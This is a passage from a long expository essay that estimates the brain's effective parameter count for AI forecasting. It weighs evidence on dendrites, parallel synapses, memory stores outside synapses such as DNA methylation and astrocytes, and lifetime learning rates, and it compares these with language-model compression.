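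Another problem with the transistor analogy is that engineers design chips so that only a transistor's on or off state matters, whereas nothing required neurons to evolve that way. The two-branch example shows that a nonlinear dendrite can do a job that no weighted sum can, and Byrnes expected microscopic worms to exploit every quirk of their few neurons. But the analogy works well for parameters. The same 22 numbers describe every transistor of one design, so a simulation of a chip with a billion transistors doesn't need 22 billion numbers. Similarly, dendritic nonlinearity can be useful and still add almost nothing to the parameter count.

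Dendrites could add much more to the computation. One commenter guessed that the network trained to imitate a neuron had 100,000 parameters and ran once a millisecond, and got 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for 10¹¹ neurons. But those numbers multiply to 10¹⁹, and the network's actual 10 million parameters would give 10²¹. With the 8,104-parameter Branch-ELM, the total is about 8 × 10¹⁷, roughly 80 times Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶. Sharing parameters between cells wouldn't lower any of these figures. The figures would matter for a forecast only if a model had to reproduce each neuron's behaviour to the millisecond.

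### Building networks with dendrites

If dendrites make neurons better at useful tasks, copying them should let an artificial network do more with fewer parameters. Spyridon Chavlis and Poirazi tested this in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2025). Each artificial neuron in their networks had several branches, each receiving only a small part of the input. On several image-classification tasks, these networks matched or beat ordinary ones while using far fewer trainable parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

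For example, a layer of 500 ordinary units that each receive all 784 pixels of a small image has 392,000 weights. A layer of 100 neurons, each with ten branches that receive 20 pixels apiece, has twice as many nonlinear elements but only 20,000 input weights and 1,000 branch weights. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out connections, which engineers can also do in networks without dendrites.

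Spieler and colleagues found a similar advantage when they tested their ELM neuron on ordinary machine-learning problems. In one, which required adding two spoken digits encoded as streams of spikes, an ELM neuron with 186,000 parameters consistently beat an LSTM with 956,000. A harder problem was to tell whether a path connected two dots in an image of about 16,000 pixels, received one pixel at a time. The ELM neuron got 77% right with about 100,000 parameters, while a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, did no better than chance. But two networks built for long sequences, with about 600,000 parameters each, reached 88% and 98%.

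As with rewiring, a dense network may need several parameters to match one synapse on a dendrite, but a network that copies the dendritic layout can match it with about one. These networks were all small, and it isn't clear how much of this reduction in parameters would remain in a model with trillions of them.

### Parallel synapses that respond differently

Several synapses from one axon onto the same neuron count as one weight only if each responds in proportion to its input. Song and Benna (2025), in *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity*, studied what happens if they don't. In their model, a synapse's response to an input x is

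h(x) = a² / (1 + e^(−s(x − t))),

an S-shaped curve with three learned numbers. The maximum response is a², t is the input at which the response rises fastest, and s sets how steep the rise is. Two such curves with different thresholds add up to a shape that neither synapse could produce alone.

In a test of how many random patterns one neuron could learn to sort into two groups, a neuron with two synapses from each of 100 axons learned about six patterns per axon. A perceptron whose weights can't change sign learns only about one. Each of the neuron's synapses had three learned numbers, which makes six per axon, so the neuron learned about one pattern per learned number, as the perceptron does. If real synapses work this way, each is worth about three parameters.

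Song and Benna also put parallel synapses in the last layer of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. These networks were 0.75 to 2 percentage points more accurate than networks without parallel synapses that had about the same number of parameters. But to imitate excitatory synapses, the researchers didn't allow negative weights in the last layer of either kind of network, a restriction that neural networks don't usually have.

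They acknowledge that it is unclear whether learning can reliably set the detailed shape of a real synapse's response. Also, most connected pairs of neurons in the human sample described earlier had only one synapse. The result is therefore weak evidence that each of the brain's synapses has three parameters, though it is a good reason not to merge every duplicate synapse into a single weight.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

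All the fits to the layer 5 cell used a rat neuron, and human neurons seem to be harder to imitate. Aizenbud and colleagues trained networks of one fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate 12 simulated human pyramidal cells and 12 from rats. They turned the quality of each fit into a functional complexity index:

index = ½ × log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)).

The average was 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells. *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), the data release for the published version, gives a lowest human score of 0.31 and a highest rat score of 0.25, so the two groups don't overlap. Converted back to AUCs, the averages are about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The network therefore fell short of a perfect AUC by about twice as much for human cells, but this doesn't mean that a human neuron computes twice as much.

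The total surface area of a cell's dendrites was the best single predictor of its score, explaining 74% of the variation. But the simulations put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so cells with longer dendrites also had more synapses. Tore and colleagues report an average dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for human neurons in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 in rodents. At that spacing, a human cell would have about twice as many synapses. Some of the extra complexity may therefore come from these additional synapses, which a synapse count already includes.

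The rest comes largely from NMDA receptors that respond more strongly and more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but didn't disappear. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release about the work, suggests the findings could inspire AI built from more powerful units. They may, but all cells of a type share the steeper receptors, so the receptors give a neuron no additional weights to learn.

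### How much dendrites add

Dendrites may add to the parameter count by letting a synapse's position store learned information. If all 8 bits per synapse in Poirazi and Mel's count were usable, compared with 2 bits for a linear neuron, each synapse would hold four times as much. The gain is probably much smaller, because an axon passes close to only a few of a neuron's branches. If its synapse could form on any of four branches, the position would hold at most 2 bits, or about one extra parameter at 2 bits per parameter. Some of that would not be learned, because chance must partly decide the branch.

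Some of this gain also overlaps with the gain from rewiring, since growing a new synapse sets both the partner and the branch, so the two factors shouldn't both count in full. Taken alone, dendrites multiply the implied parameter count by 1 to 4, and 1.5 is a reasonable guess. Starting from 100 trillion synapses, that gives 100 to 400 trillion parameters, with 150 trillion as the central estimate.

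## Memory stored outside synapses

Dendrites may change how much a synapse counts for, but the learned information is still in the synapse's strength and position. If the brain also stores memories elsewhere, a count of synapses misses them. Proposed sites include molecules inside neurons, marks on their DNA, the insulation around axons, and the glial cells that surround neurons. To matter for the parameter count, such a site must hold a lot of information that the synapses don't, because the brain has more than 1,000 synapses per neuron.

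### What most neuroscientists think

The standard view is that the brain stores lasting memories in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. In *What is memory?*, Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues (2016) wrote that there was a "clear consensus" that engrams, the physical traces of memories, lie in specific groups of synapses.

Some of the best evidence they cite comes from mice that had one eye closed for a few days early in life. New dendritic spines grew in the visual cortex, and many remained after the eye reopened and vision returned to normal. When researchers closed the eye again much later, the cortex adapted faster than usual without growing more spines. The old spines apparently preserved something from the first experience. In other experiments, learning different movements changed different sets of spines. Weakening connections in the amygdala, a region involved in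 fear, impaired a learned fear, and strengthening them restored it.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists to test whether there was a consensus on how the brain stores long-term memories. Of these, 33 had published on engrams or related work, and 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. Overall, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details".

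Participants agreed much less on what follows from this. 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory from a static map of a brain, even one that recorded every biomolecule, while 32.1% disagreed. The median participant gave a 41% chance that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

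The survey is better evidence of opinion than of where memories are stored. Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and some who agreed with the standard view called their answers "wild speculation" in the comments. The word "primarily" also leaves room for other stores, so a neuroscientist could accept both the standard view and several of the proposals below.

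### Timing inside a single cell

If a tone regularly comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The learning depends on Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, which normally fire 40 to 80 times a second and hold back the neurons that trigger the blink. After training, the tone makes certain Purkinje cells pause at the right moment, which releases the blink.

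The usual explanation is that the tone activates different inputs at different times, and learning changes the synapses that are active just before the puff. A group at Lund University tested this in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). Instead of playing a tone, they electrically stimulated the fibres that connect directly to a ferret's Purkinje cells. The stimulation had no pattern that could mark the passing of time, but the cells still learned to pause at the right moment.

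Drugs that blocked signals from neighbouring inhibitory neurons didn't abolish the pause, but blocking one type of receptor at the Purkinje cell's own synapses did (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022, *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*). The paper also reports that a single volley of incoming spikes was enough to trigger a pause, and that later volleys didn't change it. The start and end of the pause both varied in proportion to the interval the cell had learned. This is strong evidence that something inside the cell measures and stores the interval.

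*A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model in which chemical reactions within each synapse store the learned interval, so the whole cell need not share one memory. The interval would then be another quantity at the synapse, like the hidden variables described earlier.

Either version adds little to the parameter count. With 20 million Purkinje cells, one interval per cell comes to 20 million quantities. If each cell has 200,000 synapses and each synapse stores its own interval, the total is

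2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁵ = 4 × 10¹²,

or 4% of 100 trillion. Each interval probably holds only a few bits. Animals can learn intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds, a 20-fold range. If a cell's typical error were 20%, levels two standard deviations apart would give ln 20 / ln 1.4 ≈ 9 distinguishable durations, or about 3 bits.

### Whether a synapse can store a number

The cognitive scientist Charles Randy Gallistel sees Purkinje timing as evidence that the brain has to remember facts such as durations in a form it can use in later calculations. To decide which of two waits is longer, for example, an animal must retrieve both durations and compare them.

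A synapse's strength is an ambiguous record of experience, because different histories can produce the same strength. If either ten weak experiences or two strong ones would raise a synapse to 0.5, the animal can't tell from that value which happened. A molecule with many possible states could instead work like a computer's memory, holding a number until the cell needs to read it. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* makes a related argument and cites the sea slug experiments described below as evidence.

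The argument works against a theory in which each synapse has to hold a readable fact by itself. The synaptic view doesn't require this, because many synapses together can store a number that none of them represents alone. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models that recalled the birth dates of millions of invented people, and those dates were stored in ordinary weights shared among many facts. This shows that weights can store numbers, but not that brains store them this way.

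*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* lists two other objections to synaptic storage, both about time. Synapses change when the neurons on either side fire almost together, yet animals can link events hours apart. Most spines in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, while some memories last decades. The first objection isn't decisive, because a brain could replay or otherwise keep a signal from the earlier event until the later one arrives. The second applies mainly to memories that stay in the hippocampus, and many appear to move to the cortex. Researchers still disagree about how long spines last there.

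These arguments therefore don't refute the view that synapses store memories, but no experiment has decisively confirmed it either. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but acknowledged that the evidence isn't conclusive.

### Memories that return after the synapses are reset

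If synapses hold a memory, reversing the changes that learning made to them should erase it. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, tested this in *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. When something touches the slug's siphon, a tube for expelling water, the slug withdraws it. After repeated shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon withdrawn for much longer. This general increase in a response is called sensitisation.

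The team first grew pairs of sensory and motor neurons in dishes and gave them five pulses of serotonin, the chemical that carries the effect of the shocks. Within a day, the number of contact points between the neurons nearly doubled. Some cultures then received a reminder pulse followed by anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. In those cultures, the number of contact points fell back to about its original level.

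But over that day, the treated cultures lost 68% of the contacts that had appeared after training and 56% of the older ones, and grew some new ones. Even in trained cultures without this treatment, 48% of the post-training contacts and 32% of the older ones disappeared while the total held steady. The cells seemed to regulate the number of contacts rather than preserve particular ones.

In live slugs, training lengthened the withdrawal from a few seconds to almost a minute. A reminder and anisomycin brought it back to about 5 seconds. Three more rounds of shocks, which have no lasting effect on untrained slugs, then lengthened it again to 57 seconds, so something from the original training had evidently survived.

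Chen and colleagues give two explanations. The memory may have remained intact outside the synapses, which only express it, or the treatment may have erased the memory but left a "primer", a change that makes the same memory easier to form again. A primer could be a single setting in each neuron, which is much less information than the synapses had held.

*Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* gives a synaptic explanation of related experiments. In those experiments, blocking the memory returned the connections to their starting strength but did not eliminate them, which is what would happen if the drug had erased only the subset of synapses that held the memory. The turnover of old and new contacts does not fit this explanation well. But if contacts between the same two neurons are interchangeable, learning could still set one total strength for each connected pair,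 and a count with one weight per connection would already include it.

A 2015 mouse experiment in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT raised the same question. Three members of the team describe it in Poo and colleagues' article. The team altered mice so that neurons active during learning would later fire in response to light, then taught the mice to fear a box by giving them shocks there. Some mice received anisomycin straight afterwards. When they returned to the box, they showed much less fear than untreated mice, and their light-responsive neurons lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines that learning normally produces.

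But when the team shone light on the labelled neurons, the treated mice froze in fear as much as the others. Labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus were also more likely to connect to labelled neurons in the next part of the hippocampus, with or without the drug. The laboratory calls memories like these silent engrams in Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues' *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*.

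Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, count this among the most serious challenges to a purely synaptic view. But Tonegawa's team thinks the memory survived in the pattern of connections, while extra strength made it easier to retrieve. That is still storage in synapses, and the earlier estimate for rewiring already covers it. The light also did part of the work of remembering, because the experimenters' label had preserved which neurons were active during learning. (Those neurons weren't enough on their own. Silencing CA1, further along the same circuit, during learning left nothing for the light to retrieve.)

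### RNA from a trained sea slug

David Glanzman's laboratory, which had run the *Aplysia* experiments, tried to move a memory from one animal to another. Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, took RNA from the nervous systems of slugs that had received tail shocks and injected it into untrained slugs. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, carries genetic instructions and helps control which genes are active.

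A day later, the seven slugs given RNA from trained donors withdrew their siphons for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the seven given RNA from untrained donors. A drug that blocks DNA methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, prevented the effect.

The transferred memory is very simple. A sensitised slug responds more strongly to touch in general, so the RNA could have changed one setting, much as a hormone might. The researchers injected the RNA into the body cavity, where it could reach many neurons at once. To transfer a memory of a particular route or face, the RNA would have to make different changes in different neurons, and this experiment did not require that. Mace and colleagues note that researchers have so far transferred only simple memories between animals.

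### How easily a whole neuron fires

The same study suggests the setting might be how readily sensory neurons fire. When the researchers put RNA from trained slugs on sensory neurons in a dish, the neurons fired 57% more spikes in response to the same electrical current. They fired fewer spikes after receiving RNA from untrained slugs. Motor neurons showed no increase with RNA from trained slugs.

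This property, called excitability, depends on channels across the cell's membrane as well as on synapses. Learning can change it, so it could store information. Its closest counterpart in an artificial network is the threshold parameter, and each unit has only one.

One excitability setting for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons adds 0.09% to a count of 100 trillion synapses. Even ten separately learned settings per neuron add less than 1%. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* similarly concludes that a few bits per neuron hardly change an estimate of the brain's capacity.

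### Marks on DNA

A store inside the nucleus could be far larger. Neurons can attach methyl groups to DNA or chemically change the proteins that DNA winds around. Both changes are called epigenetic because they affect gene activity without altering the genetic sequence. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fear learning in rats led to methylation of one gene in the cortex, and the methylation lasted at least a month.

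Evidence also suggests that memories depend on these marks. In *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation in the consolidation and maintenance*, Pearce, Cai and colleagues (2017) found that blocking methylation could eliminate an established memory in *Aplysia*. But this doesn't show that the marks contain the memory, just as cutting a computer's power can wipe its memory even though the power supply stores no files.

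Changes in gene activity are unlikely to store the content of a memory if they end before the memory does. *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization*, a 2026 study of *Aplysia*, found that most of the changes caused by learning fade before the animal has fully forgotten. The few that last could still be important, perhaps as a primer.

In terms of capacity, a nuclear code would need surprisingly few marks to rival synapses:

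10¹⁴ synapses / 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons ≈ 1,200 marks per neuron.

The genome has millions of sites that can carry a methyl group. If each neuron could set a million of them separately, the brain would have 86 quadrillion adjustable marks, 860 times the number of synapses. DNA methylation is the only proposal here that could raise the parameter count by orders of magnitude.

Storing memories in the nucleus would require two mechanisms that *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* calls "missing links". One would carry information from synapses to the nucleus, and the other would turn the stored marks into the right pattern of spikes within the second or so it takes to recall something. The ordinary route, in which the nucleus makes RNA that travels to a synapse, is too slow for recall. Messenger RNA moves at about 0.1 to 1 micrometre a minute, so even the 15 micrometres between nucleus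 and synapses in a granule cell would take between 15 minutes and two and a half hours.

The paper proposes a faster link. Making RNA releases a by-product called pyrophosphate, which binds calcium, and calcium affects how a neuron fires. The author presents this as speculation. The proposal would have to explain how a particular set of marks produces a specific pattern of spikes.

The nucleus would also need a way to match its marks to particular synapses. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to their own hypothesis, since a neuron in a mammal's brain may have thousands or tens of thousands of partners. If the nucleus somehow kept a separate record for each synapse, it could rebuild lost ones, but the record would add no new parameters because it would only copy the strengths of existing synapses.

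### Molecules that keep synapses stable

Much of the evidence for "memory molecules" concerns molecules that preserve a synapse's strength. Francis Crick suggested that a protein could act as a switch that passes a synapse's state on to new molecules. Active copies of the protein would activate newly made ones, so the group would stay active even after all the original molecules were gone.

The enzyme PKMζ helps keep synapses strong. PsyPost's *scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* describes research in which a second protein, KIBRA, attached to synapses active during learning and held PKMζ there. Together, the two proteins could explain how a synapse stays strong while its components wear out.

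PKMζ is essential to this account, but it doesn't add a parameter. If the switch is on whenever the synapse is strong and off whenever it is weak, its state adds no information beyond the synapse's strength. Other molecules that memories depend on are even less specific. In experiments on mice, removing the gene regulator CAMTA1 disrupted memories over days, and removing another, TCF4, disrupted them over weeks. Neither result is evidence that the molecule's state differs between memories of different places.

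A molecule stores a memory's content only if different memories leave it in different states and those states can't be worked out from the synapses. None of the molecules in these experiments has been shown to meet both conditions for any memory more complicated than a changed reflex or a learned interval.

### Myelin and astrocytes

Myelin, the fatty covering on many axons, makes spikes travel faster. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list changes in myelin among the candidates for storing memories. Such changes could make a spike arrive earlier or later, which matters when a neuron responds best to signals that arrive together.

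One learned delay per axon would add at most 86 billion quantities. An axon's myelin comes in many segments, but a signal's arrival time depends on the sum of their delays, so the segments along one unbranched stretch count as one quantity. If every axon had 100 branches with separately learned delays, the total would be 8.6 trillion, or about 9% of the synapse count. This estimate is high because many axons have no myelin.

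Astrocytes are glial cells with fine branches that wrap around synapses. One astrocyte can touch a very large number of synapses, and its branches can signal to one another with calcium. In 2025, Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov proposed a mathematical model in which the strengths of the links between these branches store memories. With suitable connections, the model can hold many more memories per neuron than a Hopfield network.

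The model gets this capacity from its many adjustable links between astrocyte processes. If N neurons all connect to one another, they have about N² synapses. With one astrocyte process at each synapse, about N⁴/2 pairs of processes might be linked. A thousand neurons would have a million synapses but 500 billion possible links.

A real astrocyte probably can't adjust a separate link between every pair of its processes. If each process had learned links to only four neighbours, there would be two links per synapse (since two processes share each link), or 200 trillion in the whole brain, which would triple the parameter count. At the other extreme, one learned setting per astrocyte would add about 0.1% or less. The model shows what astrocytes could do with enough separately learned links, but nobody has shown that they have them. Mace and colleagues find growing evidence that glial cells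 support memory in neurons, but no direct causal evidence that memories are stored primarily outside neurons.

### How much these stores could add

The table compares each proposal with 100 trillion synapses.

| Proposed store | Assumption | Adjustable quantities | Share of synapse count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purkinje timing | one interval per cell | 20 million | almost nothing |
| Purkinje timing | one interval per synapse | 4 trillion | 4% |
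| Excitability | 1 to 10 settings per neuron | 86–860 billion | 0.1–0.9% |
| Myelin | 1 to 100 delays per axon | 86 billion–8.6 trillion | 0.1–9% |
| Astrocytes | one setting per cell, or two links per synapse | up to 100 billion, or 200 trillion | up to 0.1%, or 200% |
| Marks on DNA | 1,200 or 1 million per neuron | 100 trillion or 86 quadrillion | 100% or 86,000% |

Only the last two could change a forecast much, and only under assumptions that no experiment supports. The highest estimates for the others add up to about 14%. Memory outside synapses therefore multiplies the implied parameter count by 1 to 1.15, with 1.01 a reasonable guess. For 100 trillion synapses, that gives 100 to 115 trillion parameters.

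## How much a lifetime of learning puts into the synapses

Bits per synapse, rewiring and dendrites all affect how much the brain *could* store. A person may learn far less than that, and popular figures for human memory often confuse the two amounts. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* says that the brain probably stores 10 to 100 terabytes, but this is a rough estimate of capacity. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and assumes one byte per connection. Estimates of what a person has learned have to start from what people remember or take in.

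### Landauer's memory tests

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated the size of human memory without counting synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line carrying information from the past to the future, and measured how much came out.

He reanalysed experiments in which people had read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple choice, on which even a vague memory would help. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, which showed how many answers people could guess. If guessing gets half of a set of true-or-false questions right and people who saw the material get 75% right, standard information theory credits them with

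1 − [0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25)] ≈ 0.19 bits per question.

Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent studying and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Sixteen waking hours a day for 70 years come to about 1.5 billion seconds, or about 3 billion bits at that rate. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits and thinks that figure is probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

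The estimate could be too high, because the experiments tested memory over days at most, and people eventually forget much of what they can still recall after a week. It could also be too low, because the tests missed a lot of learning. Merkle mentions, for example, that Landauer didn't measure the bit rate of learning to ride a bicycle.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates a somewhat higher total from how fast people take in and act on information. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second.

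Memory contests give similar rates. One record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of about 5 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds and recalled it after a five-minute wait. A deck has 52! ≈ 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the rate was about 18 bits per second. The rates for reading and recognising objects are higher, at 28 to 50 bits per second.

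If someone absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, the total would be

10 × 3.15 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or just under 4 gigabytes. (Zheng and Meister describe this as the pace of a card-memorising champion, but at 18 bits per second it would be 7 gigabytes.) Adding everything the genome could specify brings their total to about 5 gigabytes.

These assumptions are generous about how much a person remembers, but they use a narrow definition of information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, so hitting a different key counts but hitting the same key harder doesn't. Someone learning the piano has to learn how hard to hit each key, though, so the rate measured in one task may miss information that matters in another.

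The brain might also learn from sights and sounds that people never consciously notice. Zheng and Meister address this possibility with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges in a range of orientations about 40 degrees wide instead of the usual 180, and part of their visual cortex rewired itself to match. Learning the narrower range perfectly takes only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are just as compact, since they are much the same across the visual field.

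That works for edges and colours but is less convincing for faces, tools and animals, because a person can recognise thousands of kinds of object and no single distribution of angles describes them. Zheng and Meister say nobody has convincingly proposed how unnoticed stimuli could get around the 10-bit limit. That is fair, but it isn't a measurement of how much people learn from such stimuli.

### A comparison with language models

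In 2023, Steven Byrnes estimated how much information the brain stores to help work out whether human-level AI could run on a gaming PC. He started with the roughly 10% of the cortex that he thought holds language and general knowledge. Most of what those areas store, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip, is also in a large language model.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Byrnes guessed that engineers could compress it to about 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it would still contain 100 times more of this material than any person knows. By that estimate, a person stores 1 gigabyte in a tenth of the cortex, which scales to 10 gigabytes, or about 10¹¹ bits, for the whole cortex. Reaching that total would mean storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, a rate that seemed to Byrnes, if anything, too fast.

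The factor of 100 is a guess, and the estimate depends directly on it. Scaling up from a tenth of the cortex to the whole is also uncertain, because vision and movement might need more storage than language. Byrnes answers that AI models can already recognise speech, pick out objects in images and control robots reasonably well, and that each of these models could probably be compressed to under a gigabyte.

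In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, or 10¹² bits, after a reader brought up people with exceptional memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this took about 3 gigabytes, and possibly much more, since Peek also memorised phone books. Ordinary prose may need only 1 bit per character, in which case 9,000 books of 500,000 characters each come to 4.5 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. Peek's memory is hard to reconcile with Landauer's total, but it doesn't by itself require Byrnes's tenfold increase.

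### The gap in parameters

The table converts each estimate at 3.6 bits per parameter, the most that Morris and colleagues found small language models could memorise on average.

| Estimate | Bits | Parameters | Times fewer than 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ | 280 million | 360,000 |
| Zheng and Meister | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion | 12,000 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10¹¹ | 28 billion | 3,600 |
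| Byrnes, 2024 | 10¹² | 280 billion | 360 |

At 2 bits per parameter, the figure for invented facts, every parameter count would be 1.8 times as high. That difference is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between the lowest and highest estimates. Even the highest estimate corresponds to well below the trillion or so parameters of the largest networks, and to only a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

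*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* concludes from the gap between what synapses can hold and what a lifetime of learning puts into them that the brain must interleave its memories heavily, as a hologram does. But the gap would be the same if every memory had thousands of synapses to itself. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain has room to store memories wastefully, through either redundancy or inefficient learning rules. But they don't think it keeps many spare copies of whole neurons. In the primate retina, one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field with very little overlap, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind part of the field.

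Byrnes suggests that the waste arises because synapses both store information and calculate with it. If 1,000 calculations in different parts of the brain need the same fact, the brain may have to store it in 1,000 synapses. The repeated edge detectors of the visual cortex fit this explanation well, but Byrnes admits to having no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

### Hinton's seconds and synapses

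One can also start from the number of synapses and ask what could set them all. In his lecture slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton notes that people have 10¹⁴ synapses and live for 10⁹ seconds, which works out to 100,000 synapses for each second of life. Teachers can't supply enough information to set that many, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second.

In these slides, Hinton uses the two numbers to make a point about noise in neural signals and doesn't say where the missing information would come from. But elsewhere in the lecture, he says that when a network learns to model its inputs before it learns labels, most of the information in its weights comes from the inputs.

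*What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (Hinton, 2005) comes closer to the conclusion that perception must supply the information. It estimates that vision uses about 10¹³ synapses and that visual experience lasts a few hundred million seconds. Hinton bets that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm that can use detailed correction signals, each covering a huge number of connections at once. He says such signals provide "millions of bits of information every second".

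The senses do deliver enough. Zheng and Meister estimate that one human cone cell transmits 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye transmit about 1.6 billion. Circuits in the retina compress this to at most 100 million bits per second in the optic nerve. Over 10⁹ seconds, that comes to

10⁸ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ bits,

or 1,000 bits for every synapse in the brain. Learning would need to keep only 0.1% of it to put one bit in each synapse.

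Learning may not keep that much. Someone who spends an hour in a familiar room receives hundreds of billions of bits through each eye but may learn almost nothing from them, because nearly all of them were predictable. A correction signal can also leave behind fewer bits than it contains, since one correction can repeat or undo another. So the argument shows that perception could fill the synapses and that explicit teaching couldn't. To conclude that the synapses are full, one must also assume that data has to determine the strength of every synapse, which Hinton doesn't believe.

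### Learning with parameters to spare

In the AIhub interview *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton treats each fixation of the eyes as one training example. People make perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime and have 100 trillion synapses, or 10,000 synapses per fixation. Statisticians traditionally expected a model with so many parameters per example to fit the quirks of its training examples and fail on new ones.

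Hinton tried the same ratio on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The ratio required a network of about half a billion parameters, and the network worked. According to Hinton, it very quickly stopped making errors on the training examples, so it had no errors left to correct and stopped learning before it could pick up their quirks.

The correct labels for 60,000 digits contain about 200,000 bits, or 0.0004 bits for each of the network's parameters. Zheng and Meister's lifetime total comes to 0.0003 bits per synapse. The two figures are close partly by luck, and the images contain much more information than the labels. But a network can evidently learn well with nearly all of its capacity unused, so the small amount that people remember is not evidence that the brain could have learned it with fewer synapses.

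The experiment also doesn't show that the spare parameters were needed. The network in Hinton's 2005 paper had about 1.7 million parameters, roughly 300 times fewer, and misread only 1.25% of new digits.

There are reasons to think spare capacity helps when examples are scarce. Byrnes accepted this in the 2024 revision and admitted to having been sloppy about the difference between capacity and useful content. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on a single word has enormous capacity but has stored almost nothing. Byrnes now pictures most of the cortex's capacity as a scratchpad for tracking a huge number of unlikely ideas about the world, in case evidence builds up for one of them. After training, an engineer could discard the scratchpad and keep the small part that turned out to be right.

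Engineers already do something like this in two ways. One is distillation, in which they train a small network to copy the outputs of a large one. Hinton points out in the interview that you can train one network using only a large enough set of another's inputs and outputs. The small network also learns more from each example than it would from a label. The label on a digit might be "2", while the large network's output might be 90% for 2, 9% for 7 and 1% for everything else, which also shows that this 2 looks a bit like a 7.

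Engineers prune a neural network by deleting the weights that matter least, often those closest to zero, and usually training the rest a little more. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found in 2019 that small image-recognition networks could lose 80 to 90% of their weights or more. When they reset the surviving weights to their original starting values and trained again, the pruned networks did as well as the full ones, but they did worse with new random starting values. This suggests that a large network is useful partly because it contains more candidate subnetworks, some of which happen to have good starting values.

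Language models can be compressed too, but the demonstrated reductions are small next to the gaps in the table. In 2024 a team at Nvidia used pruning and distillation to shrink a model with 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and 4 billion, which made it about two and four times smaller. This took as little as one-fortieth of the text needed to train models of those sizes from scratch. Matching the estimates of human memory would require shrinking a model by hundreds or thousands of times.

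### Whether compact storage costs more computation

Jacob Cannell, who has also written about brains and AI timelines, raised a different objection to Byrnes's estimate. He argued that if the brain's memories are as compressible as Byrnes thinks, using them in compressed form would take much more computation. For example, a table of the squares of every whole number up to a million needs a million entries, but looking up an answer takes one step. The rule "multiply the number by itself" takes almost no space to store but requires a multiplication every time.

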